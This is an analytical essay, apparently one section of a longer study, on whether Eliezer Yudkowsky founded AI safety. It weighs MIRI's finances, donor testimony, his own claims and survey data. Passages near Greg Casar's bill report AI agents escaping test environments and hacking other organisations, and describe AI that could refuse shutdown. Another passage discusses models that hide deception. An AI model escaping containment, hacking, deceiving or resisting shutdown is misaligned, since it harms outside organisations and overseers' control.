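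Soares ran the institute until 2023, when Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, became chief executive. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. By then the institute had moved towards warning the public and policymakers about AI, and under Bourgon it started an AI governance team. Its mathematical research team, led by Garrabrant, left in June 2024 to work independently.

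The table uses ProPublica's figures for selected years, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Head | Income | Spending | Salaries and wages | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Vassar | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 2014 | Muehlhauser | 1.13 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 2.19 |
| 2017 | Soares | 5.94 | 2.12 | 1.17 | 7.65 |
| 2020 | Soares | 7.84 | 7.72 | 4.11 | 9.56 |
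| 2021 | Soares | 25.56 | 6.81 | 3.98 | 29.61 |
| 2024 | Bourgon | 1.53 | 6.51 | 4.31 | 15.24 |

Two gifts of cryptocurrency in May 2021 made up 78 per cent of that year's contributions. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million, of which the institute could spend only $2.5 million a year, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. These gifts allowed the institute to spend $13.4 million more than it received over the next three years.

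### How much the largest donors gave

MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,872 donors over the institute's history. The list gives lifetime totals of $15.9 million for Open Philanthropy, $5.4 million for Buterin, $1,631,447 for Jaan Tallinn and $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation. Tallinn was a donor by the winter of 2010, when he and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 of other people's gifts. In 2020 he gave $823,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that MIRI lists separately at $3.4 million, so some of his money may appear under the fund's name.

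These totals include matching funds, and the list omits anyone who didn't want to appear. The tax filings are a better basis for working out each donor's share. From 2010 to 2024 the institute received $61.6 million in contributions. Open Philanthropy's four grants made up 23 per cent of that, and the anonymous gift of 2021 made up 25 per cent. Together with Buterin, these two donors gave more than half of the money.

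Thiel's total looks small compared with these sums, but most of the larger gifts came after he stopped giving, around 2015, and each dollar mattered more to the institute's survival in 2007 than in 2021.

Some donors also had a formal say in how the institute was run. Evans, who has given $639,196, chaired the board from at least 2014 to 2022. Two of the board's five members in 2021, Evans and Blake Borgeson, had each given more than $500,000 by 2026.

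### Did the institute and its founder need each other?

Without Emerson and the early donors, the institute would probably have closed or stayed very small. Yudkowsky had asked publicly for someone to run it, and its balance before Thiel's first gift would not have covered a year of its 2011 staff costs. Later, it could more easily have survived the loss of any one person. Without Thiel's $250,000 in 2010, the institute would still have taken in about $665,000 and spent $645,000. That assumes his withdrawal wouldn't have put off other donors, which seems optimistic.

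Some of these people probably wouldn't have come without Yudkowsky. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first encountered it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel he published in instalments from 2010. Other nonprofits don't usually find donors through their founder's fiction, so this is good evidence that his writing brought in money nobody else would have raised. Most of the visiting fellows who came through LessWrong probably wouldn't have come without him either.

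Muehlhauser is a less certain case. He wrote that Good's paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine convinced him before he had heard of transhumanism or the singularity. So he could have reached the subject without Yudkowsky, but in 2011 the institute was one of the few places to work on it.

Open Philanthropy's support owed the least to Yudkowsky personally. Karnofsky had known Yudkowsky's arguments since at least 2011 and still declined to recommend the institute. Timelines links the much larger 2017 grant to the success of *Logical Induction*, which Yudkowsky didn't write. Muehlhauser's move to Open Philanthropy in 2015 may also have helped, although the records don't show his role in the grants.

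The institute's pay roughly indicates how much it valued Yudkowsky. In 2014 it paid him $103,120 and Muehlhauser, who ran it, $67,000. In 2024 it paid him $599,970 and Bourgon $241,531. Yudkowsky sat on the board that oversaw the institute, so these salaries are not an independent judgement. From 2018 to 2021, a programmer, Edward Kmett, also earned far more than he did.

Yudkowsky's fame didn't bring in donations automatically. In 2024, the year after his TIME article, contributions fell to $595,907, less than in 2010. In December 2025, three months after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the institute held its first fundraiser since 2019 and raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, more than half of them new. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports another $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.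 Early in 2026 the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, so two people again provided most of the money.

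## Testimony from donors and heads of AI companies

Tax filings show how much the institute's donors gave, but not why. Of the donors, Jaan Tallinn has best explained his reasons. In *Dissident Messages*, his chapter in the essay collection *Possible Minds* (2019), he describes meeting Yudkowsky at a restaurant in California in March 2009. He had been reading Yudkowsky's blog and wanted to discuss it in person. They talked for four hours, and Tallinn writes that Yudkowsky's message went on to dominate his own work.

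Tallinn's later actions support his account. He was donating to the Singularity Institute by the winter of 2010. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and funds work on it, in 2014. Yudkowsky influenced both organisations through Tallinn, though he did not start or run either.

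Tallinn also had little reason to exaggerate. He has invested in DeepMind and in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and praising a man who wants such companies to stop does nothing for those investments. He credits Yudkowsky with convincing him, but his chapter traces the warning back to much earlier writers, Turing and Wiener.

### Thiel as patron and opponent

Peter Thiel started giving several years before Tallinn, but his support is weaker evidence that Yudkowsky persuaded anyone of the danger. Someone who gave money in 2006 to an institute founded to build a Friendly AI might have cared about making AI safe, getting it built, or both. Thiel's later remarks suggest that he cared more about getting it built.

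Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a dinner in Los Angeles in November 2023 where Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the people at OpenAI to believe in his ideas. Altman did not take the warning very seriously. OpenAI's board fired him a few days later and took him back within a week, but the directors said they fired him because he had not been consistently candid with them. Thiel didn't work at OpenAI, so he was guessing when he said half.

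By 2025 Thiel was attacking Yudkowsky by name. Gizmodo quotes recordings of a lecture he gave that September, in which he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

Thiel wasn't trying to flatter Yudkowsky, but he still had a reason to exaggerate his influence. He invests in technology companies and argues that fear of science is holding the world back, which is more persuasive if the people spreading that fear are powerful. His remarks are decent evidence that Yudkowsky has become a symbol of opposition to AI, but they don't help establish who started the field.

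### How DeepMind found its first large investor

Several people credit Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get its start. The London company, founded in 2010 to build AGI, now belongs to Google. The story runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2006 Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, knew Yudkowsky's ideas.
2. Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, at University College London. They started DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, and needed an investor who would back AGI without expecting a product soon.
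3. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010.
4. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel.
5. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and knew that Thiel played. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), he talked to Thiel about how the bishop and the knight balance each other, and this won the founders a proper meeting.
6. Thiel's venture firm put in £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million, by Metz's account. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

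Kevin Roose's New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, which DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, mentions that he introduced DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Roose writes that Google owes some of its success in AI to Yudkowsky because of this introduction, but doesn't say who told him about it. Alton writes more carefully that Yudkowsky "played a role in introducing" the founders to the funder. Altman has said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded, but Altman was running a location-sharing start-up in 2010, so he presumably heard this from somebody else. Yudkowsky very probably did make the introduction, but it is less clear how much it mattered.

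Hassabis went to the Summit looking for money and had prepared what he would say to Thiel. He still needed access to Thiel, which he got through the institute's network. People other than Yudkowsky, including Emerson and Willey, had built much of that network. Hassabis might have approached Thiel at the event even without an introduction from Yudkowsky.

Legg's own account of his beginnings gives more weight to Ray Kurzweil. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he formed his views on when human-level AI would arrive. That explains why he expected AGI but not why he feared it, since Kurzweil is an optimist. In 2011, Legg told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. He had spent years around Goertzel and Yudkowsky by then,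 and some of the worry may have come from their arguments.

### Altman's posts of February 2023

Of the people who run AI companies, Altman has given Yudkowsky the most credit. On 3 February 2023, he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind when respectable people would hardly discuss the subject, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". In a second post, Altman said Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

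Yudkowsky was unlikely to take this as a compliment. Digitalwala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a blog's copy of a press article, suggests that Altman was trolling him. It reports that Yudkowsky cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created, thinking humanity had shown it would not rise above its worst habits.

Altman may also have meant it. The previous December he had written that the benefits of AGI would be "so amazing" that they were worth the frightening moments and disruption. In the post about the Nobel Prize, he added that the safest course was probably for AGI to come soon and then improve gradually. If he believed this, he could have sincerely thanked Yudkowsky for speeding up AGI and still enjoyed annoying him.

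Altman's claim about OpenAI is harder to reconcile with what he wrote when he was planning it. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. That May he argued in an e-mail to Musk that people would almost certainly build AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The e-mail became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

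These documents date from before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, so they are better evidence of Altman's motives than a post he wrote seven years later. They point to Bostrom and Google, but Yudkowsky could have influenced both. Bostrom acknowledges debts to him in his book, and Google's lead in AI owed a good deal to DeepMind. In the second part of his 2015 essay, Altman also thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who was still running Yudkowsky's institute. So Yudkowsky's influence may have been "critical" but indirect, passing through one or two intermediaries. Altman didn't say in the later post whether he meant direct or indirect influence.

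Altman also stood to benefit from saying that Yudkowsky had helped to cause work like OpenAI's. ChatGPT was two months old, and Yudkowsky was the best-known person arguing that such work would kill everyone. The claim made Yudkowsky's warnings look self-defeating, and it let Altman present OpenAI as having grown out of concern about safety.

### Is starting a race the same as starting a field?

Altman credited Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI, which is almost the opposite of founding a field devoted to preventing catastrophe from it. Most people who quote the post in Yudkowsky's favour don't mention this. Convincing someone that a technology is important can be enough to make him build it, even if he ignores the warning that came with it. Kurzweil similarly convinced Legg that AGI was important.

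The two kinds of influence overlapped, though. DeepMind and OpenAI both hired people to work on safety, and researchers from the two companies co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. If Yudkowsky helped bring either company about, he also helped create a place where a good deal of later safety research happened. He deserves limited credit for the research itself, because the companies paid for it and Christiano, who led much of it at OpenAI, had rejected Yudkowsky's agenda.

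The posts are mainly relevant to one of the six achievements that make up the sole-founder claim, gathering a community. Altman's phrase "many of us" is first-hand testimony that Yudkowsky reached people who later became very important in AI. Altman didn't say who they were, how many there were, or what they would have done without Yudkowsky.

### Musk and the people who name other routes

Roose lists Musk with Altman among the AI leaders who have cited Yudkowsky's ideas, but Musk's early statements suggest that other people influenced him. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) dates Musk's concern about AI to 2012, when Hassabis told him that AI could be a danger even to people who had escaped to Mars. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to monitor its work. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous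 than nuclear weapons.

The following January, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, which funded grants to 37 research teams. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky can claim sole credit for this money, since Musk had named Bostrom, and Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky had persuaded, had co-founded the institute.

Musk knew LessWrong's culture by 2018, when he met the musician Grimes through a pun they had both made on "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from the site about an AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. This shows that LessWrong's ideas had spread well beyond the site, although Yudkowsky didn't come up with the thought experiment and had deleted the original post.

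Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, has a claim to an earlier start than Yudkowsky. The first edition came out in 1995, a year before Yudkowsky's first essays, and had a short section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Russell did not make the danger from AI his main subject until nearly twenty years later, after he had cited Yudkowsky in the 2009 edition. His interest began independently, but it is harder to call his later work independent of Yudkowsky.

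Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, gave a different explanation when he left Google in May 2023 to speak about the danger. He said the newest language models had changed his mind. Copies of one model can each learn something different and share it all at once, which no group of people can do, so he came to think that digital minds might be better than biological ones. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the same methods, dates his own change of view to ChatGPT.

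Both men had spent decades in AI without making its dangers their main concern. Yudkowsky had been publishing on the subject for most of that time, but his writing evidently was not enough to make them take it up. People forget where they first met an idea, though, and an argument that seemed absurd in 2010 may have made it easier to recognise the danger in 2023. Bostrom's book, which is named as a source, is also not independent of Yudkowsky. These accounts are strong evidence against the claim that everyone important came to the subject through him, but weaker evidence that he had no influence on the people who give them.

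### Greg Casar and the book

Yudkowsky may also have persuaded a member of Congress. Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat from Texas, is working with Senator Bernie Sanders on a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere. Casar and Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

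The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in his newsletter, thezvi, that Casar was "existential risk pilled directly" by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks the book prepared Casar to react when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction. Mowshowitz has argued for years that AI could kill everyone, and he introduces the story as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work. He quotes nothing from Casar to support the story.

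Casar gives other reasons when he speaks for himself. In a radio interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he called superintelligence an "AI superweapon" that could refuse to be turned off and might develop nuclear weapons. He also cited a poll in which about 70 per cent of Americans supported an immediate ban. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that he argued at a conference that month that if Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sign statements comparing AI to nuclear weapons, the country needs an agency for AI like the one it created for nuclear weapons.

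The hacking incidents are another possible cause. Representatives Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez led a letter, published by Casar's office, asking the Speaker of the House for immediate hearings because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed models escaping from test environments and hacking other organisations. Coxon's resignation can't explain the bill, because Sanders and Casar had already announced it. The resignation may have made Casar more insistent, and Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) took its headline from his response to warnings by Anthropic researchers that month.

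The book may still have influenced Casar. A politician who wants votes for a bill has good reason to cite polls, break-ins and chief executives, which carry more weight with colleagues than a book by two campaigners. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Casar wants governments to stop superintelligence through an international agreement.

But their reasoning differs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would escape control, while Casar treats being impossible to control as part of what "superintelligent" means. Under his definition, a company could say that its machine was controllable and therefore legal. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that can be controlled. If Casar did learn the argument from them, he has simplified it for a general audience or taken only part of it.

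Soares has described a wider change in Congress. He told the magazine Intelligencer, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. At a meeting he had arranged with one representative in September 2026, about six lawmakers came through, asking how much time was left and what to do. The book had been on sale for a year by then. If it had been the main cause, lawmakers should have shown this interest sooner, so the break-ins and resignations probably did more to bring them to the meeting. The book may still explain why they wanted to see Soares.

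Another member of Congress, the California Democrat Brad Sherman, held up a copy of the book at a hearing, recommended it and said that the title told the whole story. He had warned about superintelligence in a speech in 2007, eighteen years before the book came out.

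## How Yudkowsky describes his own role

In June 2022 Yudkowsky claimed to have worked out the dangers of advanced AI "using the null string as input". "Null string" is a programmer's term for text with no characters, so he meant that nobody had given him the argument. His own earlier writings contradict at least part of this claim.

Yudkowsky's statements about himself are good evidence of what he intended and how he saw his work, but poor evidence that he was first, because to know that he would have to know what everyone else had thought and written. He also cannot observe whether others would have done the work without him.

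### Posts from 2000 and essays about 2000 to 2003

In *RELI*, posted to the Extropians list on 23 July 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he had just told his Orthodox Jewish family that he did not share their beliefs. He was proud that he had begun disagreeing with their religion at five, and said he had been spared the crisis other people go through when they lose their faith. He sent the post four days before he and the Atkinses incorporated the Singularity Institute, and he was already presenting himself as someone who sees through a mistake early and without help, though the post isn't about AI.

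Yudkowsky explained his motives in another post to the list, *Sanity (was: Survey)*, probably from that December. He imagined that self-copying nanomachines had destroyed the Earth and left him in orbit with four other people, no computers and a month's food. He wrote that he would then give up on the singularity and look after his own happiness, which would be 20 per cent of humanity's. He said his altruism came from being "one person on a planet of six billion". This is decent evidence that he wanted to help humanity as a whole, and he based that aim on arithmetic that applies to everybody, not on any special role for himself.

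Dated e-mails like these are more reliable than his early web pages, which he kept revising. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* was puzzled that the 1996 essay on the singularity mentions the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist. Another replied that the earliest copy he could find had been updated in 2000.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his early mistakes, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the series by Yudkowsky and Ruby on LessWrong's wiki, dates the events to roughly 2000 to 2003, with a "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003. He has consistently admitted errors of this kind. When the science writer John Horgan asked him in a 2016 interview whether he was religious, he answered that people who make a mistake should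 say "Oops" and not look for some way they were a little right (Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*).

On his homepage, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. He helped found the institute during that period.

### The argument in AGI Ruin

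Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave 43 numbered points about why AGI is likely to kill everyone. Most are about technical problems, but near the end he turned to the people working on them. His argument there runs roughly as follows:

1. The ability that matters most is noticing fatal difficulties without somebody else arguing you into it. He has this ability, but he can't explain it and doesn't know how to teach it.
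2. Reading the list therefore can't make anyone a core alignment researcher. To be his peer, a person would need to be able to "spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you".
3. Apparently nobody did so, although he had been busy with other things for about five years.
4. So "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that".

Yudkowsky meant this as bad news. He wrote that he had never had the stamina to be a star researcher, and that he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, but had failed. He thought that in a world likely to survive, plenty of people would point out lethal problems and nobody would treat those people as special. He also said that some of his analysis was guaranteed to be wrong. He allowed that others might have the same knowledge but be unable to write it down clearly, though he didn't expect this.

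In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed to be irreplaceable, but he did not claim credit for AI safety as it then existed. He did not think the field was being "remotely productive". He thought most of its members chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that another billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise.

In 2022, Yudkowsky said that he had entered what he called "this death game" 21 years earlier and that other effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) had discovered it seven years earlier. Those dates would be 2001 and 2015. The second is too late, because Karnofsky, whose charity evaluator was closely tied to that movement, had accepted the danger by 2012.

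### Was there really no input?

In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, one reader remarked that Yudkowsky's claim to have started from an empty string did not quite fit the *Coming of Age* essays. The reader didn't elaborate, but the mailing lists support the point. Other subscribers were worrying about seed AI in 1999, when Yudkowsky was not, so he had encountered the warning before he came to believe it.

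His claim is more plausible if "this stuff" refers to the specific technical difficulties on the list. He began the post by assuming readers already understood orthogonality and instrumental convergence, so he may not have counted them among his discoveries. But much of the list depends on those two theses, which owe at least as much to Bostrom and Omohundro as to him.

The test of whether someone could write the list unprompted is also flawed, because by 2022 most people working on alignment had read Yudkowsky or somebody influenced by him and could no longer show what they would have noticed without him. The test is fair only for people who wrote before him or independently of him. Wiener, Good, Minsky and Hibbard each noticed at least one serious difficulty without his help, though none of them produced anything like a list of 43 points.

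### Why nobody else had written the list

Several commenters disputed what Yudkowsky inferred from other people's silence. One suggested that Christiano, Soares and others could have written the document but thought they had better things to do. Another said he had learned little from it.

Suppose ten people could have written such a list, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding to do it in those five years. The chance that none of them would is

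$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so silence would be unsurprising even with ten capable people. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about one in a thousand, and Yudkowsky's inference would be much stronger. The argument therefore depends on how much other researchers wanted to write a list like his, and he gave little evidence about that.

Others may also have expected less attention for a post like *AGI Ruin*. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had announced in a post that he and his institute would aim for "death with dignity", since he believed humanity was not going to solve alignment. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a similar post by another author would not have had nearly as much impact. *AGI Ruin* got a similar reception. Zvi Mowshowitz, who doesn't work in AI safety, says in his reply, *On AGI Ruin*, that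 anonymous sponsors paid him to write it.

Other commenters said much of the material was already in print. Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had matched points on the list to passages in earlier writing. A defender of Yudkowsky accepted two of the matches he checked but rejected a third. That match was for the point that an AI able to imitate human writing perfectly would have to think as powerfully as a human, and that such thinking is dangerous in itself. Another reader agreed that little of the list was unpublished, but guessed that Yudkowsky's real complaint was that nobody else was adding to it. This reader thought even Hubinger's paper had mainly made Yudkowsky's older idea of "demons" respectable enough to publish.

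Someone, most likely Hubinger, then offered five more problems off the top of his head. One was that nobody can verify that a model is safe without access to its training process, because a deceptive model could hide its deception with cryptography. Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn them into a post and keep going for as long as he could, but said his own list was meant to cover more central difficulties. The exchange suggests that other researchers could extend the list quickly when asked. But it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard, because he had prompted them by publishing his list.

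One commenter, whose details fit Wei Dai, had been arguing about AI risk for nearly two decades. He wrote that he had been more pessimistic than Yudkowsky until recently, had argued in 2004 against the institute's attempt to build a safe AI, and had since made a somewhat similar list of his own. He put the chance of a good outcome at about 20 per cent, so he had reached many of the same worries without being nearly certain of doom. But he made his 2004 arguments on SL4, Yudkowsky's own mailing list, which makes him a better example of someone who could have done the job than of someone who came to it independently.

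In another comment, the writer pointed out that the novelist George Eliot had in 1879 imagined machines superseding people, and that Turing had expected them to take control. He thought both were speculating about the course of the universe, and that planning to do something about it was "an additional act of audacity". This is a fair description of how Yudkowsky differed from Turing, but less so of how he differed from Good, who had proposed an association to discuss safeguards.

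### The corrigibility challenge

Readers asked why Yudkowsky hadn't challenged anybody to write such a list before concluding that nobody could. Two weeks later, in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) replied with a test, inviting them to compete with a list of principles for corrigible AI that he was writing in an afternoon as part of an online novel. He said he didn't really believe in such tests, because he would fail many that other people had built around something they found easy. That is also a good objection to using *AGI Ruin* as a test of who his peers are.

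In the challenge he made his most specific claim to priority, saying that as far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except two. He gave "low impact" and "shutdownability" as examples of his own inventions. He credited quantilization, in which a system picks at random from its better options rather than seeking the best one, to Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at his institute. The other exception was myopia, in which a system's goals cover only the near future. He wasn't sure who had first connected it with corrigibility.

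Whether Yudkowsky invented shutdownability depends on what counts as inventing it, since Good had worried about the off switch long before him and Armstrong had worked out a formal approach to it. This would probably not trouble Yudkowsky, who said he wouldn't find it hopeful if somebody else had published "low impact" first, because such ideas are easy to propose but hard to make work.

In about 40 minutes, one participant wrote down 15 principles, including tripwires and a penalty for acquiring resources. Someone, probably Yudkowsky, replied that it was the "best list so far". The participant agreed that Yudkowsky was better than anyone at writing fiction about alignment, but did not agree that he had invented all but two of the principles.

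Christiano declined to compete because he didn't think a list was useful. He was more interested in why honest and deceptive behaviour differ in kind. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase, it can get a good rating by admitting it, or by replacing the vase and lying so well that the owner never finds out. A clumsy cover-up gets a bad rating, so a gap separates the two ways to succeed, and Christiano hoped that understanding this gap would help. Yudkowsky's test doesn't distinguish people who prefer that question to his from people who can't answer his.

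### Whom he credits

Yudkowsky named more of his sources in the 1990s than he does in *AGI Ruin*. The 1998 e-mails in which he credited Regis, Vinge and More are better evidence of where his ideas came from than that summary, which he wrote 24 years later. He still credits Good with the term "intelligence explosion" on his homepage, but he has not accepted that the paperclip example came from Bostrom.

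Yudkowsky seems to regret failing to stop the danger more than getting too much credit. In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, a reader who objected to its insults also told him that he had done "an amazing job of building the AI safety field". Yudkowsky replied to the objection but not to the compliment. He wrote that he had spent years being more polite, and that people had nodded along and gone on living their lives.

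Roose's September 2025 profile, based partly on conversations with Yudkowsky, gives a similar picture. In the version DT Next reprinted, Roose writes that nothing Yudkowsky and his allies did slowed AI down or eased Yudkowsky's fears. The claim that Yudkowsky "more or less invented" the field is Roose's own.

### Two biographies from the institute

On his homepage, Yudkowsky says he has two roles, one in human rationality and one in AI, and gives his job as "full-time Research Fellow". He doesn't describe himself there as the founder of anything.

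His institute, MIRI, has described him in different ways over time. In an older biography, which must date from 2014 or later, it calls him a "decision theorist" who is "widely cited" for his writing on the long-term future of AI. MIRI credits his work in mathematical logic with shaping its research, and also mentions that he has co-written with Bostrom and written popular introductions to rationality.

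MIRI's current description of him was written after TIME's 2023 list, which it cites. MIRI calls him a "founding researcher", as Penguin does, and says he helped shape research both at MIRI and at other centres. It also credits him with helping to bring the risk of extinction to a mainstream audience. The description no longer mentions decision theory, rationality or Bostrom.

Yudkowsky's record before 2014 was the same when both versions were written. By 2023, however, alignment had become a well-known subject that people wanted to trace to a founder, and the institute had turned from mathematical research towards warning the public. "Founding researcher" suits the work of warning the public better than "decision theorist" does. The institute has more to gain than anyone from calling him the field's sole founder, but it does not call him that.

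## Surveys, citations and academic histories

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy asked 217 people, mostly from a network Yudkowsky had helped to build, what had led them to work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Yudkowsky's writings were among the seven highest-ranked influences, as were Bostrom's writings and FHI. The answers fit the claim that Yudkowsky was one of several founders much better than the claim that he was the only one.

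### Open Philanthropy's survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, most of whom they or their advisers expected to do unusually valuable work. They offered each person $200 to complete a questionnaire that took about three hours, and about 90 per cent did. Rose (2021) reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 39 per cent of respondents had or were working towards a doctorate, and 61 per cent had studied at one of fifteen leading universities.

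Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. An item gained 10 points for each person it had helped a lot, 3 for each it had helped and 1 for each it had helped slightly. It lost the same amounts for harm.

Seven items did well on several measures, and Rose listed them in no particular order:

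- 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice
- the Centre for Effective Altruism
- local and university effective altruism groups
- FHI
- Bostrom's works
- Yudkowsky's works
- the works of Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for writing about poverty and animals

No item received more than 10 per cent of the points. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have more than 100 times the impact of the rest, but the top items scored about 40 times as many points as the bottom ones. If nearly everyone had entered the field through Yudkowsky, his works should have been far ahead of the rest.

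His institute was also on the list, but not in either of Rose's top two groups. The second group was OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning and ran workshops with the institute. Rose asked respondents to rate LessWrong separately from Yudkowsky's own essays, so his share depends on how much of the site's influence we credit to him as its founder. Even if we credit him generously, most of the points still go to other people, because organisations of all kinds received 60 to 70 per cent of the total and writings by all authors only 20 to 30 per cent.

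On a measure that included conversations, writings fell to about 15 per cent, while specific people received about 30 per cent. Some of those conversations may have been with Yudkowsky, but talking to him can't have been how respondents usually first encountered these ideas. Rose read each respondent's account of that first encounter and found that no individual had introduced more than two respondents.

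Some respondents had started with LessWrong or with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Only about 4 per cent named a class at school or university as their first contact, and even fewer named Bostrom's work. Others came through Wait But Why, a popular blog whose post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil. They credited the blog, although some of its ideas had reached it through Bostrom, and some of Bostrom's had come from Yudkowsky.

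The results also depended on whether respondents were shown a list or answered freely. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the measures with a list, but 13th or 15th on those without one. Respondents knew it was paying for the survey, and many worked for organisations it funded. Yudkowsky's works did well on both kinds of measure, so their place among the leading seven probably doesn't depend on being listed.

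### Whom the surveys reached

Rose and Zabel chose respondents with help from well-connected people in each area of work, some of whom worked for organisations on the list. Leaders of the listed organisations, including Yudkowsky's institute, also commented on the questionnaire. Rose and Zabel were therefore probably more likely to invite people who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays than people who had come to it through a university department.

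Suppose Yudkowsky brought in a share $p$ of everyone in the field, and those people were $k$ times as likely as others to be invited. His share of the sample would be

$$\frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

If Yudkowsky had brought in 10 per cent of the people in the field, and they were three times as likely as the others to be invited to a survey, he would appear to have brought in 25 per cent. Nobody knows how much more likely they actually were to be invited, so the survey results cannot be reliably corrected.

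Another bias, from the survey's timing, works against Yudkowsky. Rose and Zabel wanted people who had come to their advisers' attention since 2017, and Rose thinks most of the influences they recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018. Yudkowsky finished the Sequences in 2009. The survey would usually have missed someone who read them that year and joined his institute in 2011. It was also done too early to include anyone who took up the subject after ChatGPT's release.

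The survey also missed people who had considered this work and turned away, including any whom Yudkowsky put off entirely. Respondents reported negative reactions more often to writings and organisations associated with LessWrong's style of reasoning than to others. The sample also extended beyond AI. Many respondents worked on engineered diseases or on recruiting people to effective altruism, which helps explain why Singer ranked so highly.

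Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs larger surveys of the effective altruism movement, which supplies many of the field's recruits. In one early survey of the movement, LessWrong was the most common way people had discovered it, but the organisers of the early surveys found many respondents by posting the questionnaire on LessWrong. By the *EA Survey 2019*, LessWrong had clearly become a less common route into the movement, and 80,000 Hours had brought in 17 per cent of new members in each of the previous two years. In the *EA Survey 2020*, 16.3 per cent of all respondents had first heard of the movement from somebody they knew and 12.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours. Podcasts accounted for 15.2 per cent of those who joined in 2020.

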